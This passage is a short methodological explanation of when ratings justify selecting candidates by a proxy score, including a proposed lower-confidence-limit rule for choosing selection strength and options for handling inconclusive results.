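Sometimes the ratings don't support any amount of selection. If A is negative, even weak selection makes the outcome worse. If A is close to zero or its estimate is very uncertain, the ratings can't show whether selection would help.

Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer decide in advance on the smallest gain worth having. The developer then calculates a lower 95% confidence limit for the whole gain curve and uses the strongest selection for which that limit stays above the minimum. Choi and colleagues haven't tested whether such limits are correct 95% of the time.

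If the limit falls below the minimum, the result is inconclusive, and more ratings may help. Developers could, for example, rate each of 300 items a second time and reuse those ratings for other proxies, as long as the items and the meaning of the ratings stay the same. But extra ratings reduce only sampling error, so if the new candidates will differ from the rated ones, developers have to rate some of the new ones, select less strongly or stop using the proxy.
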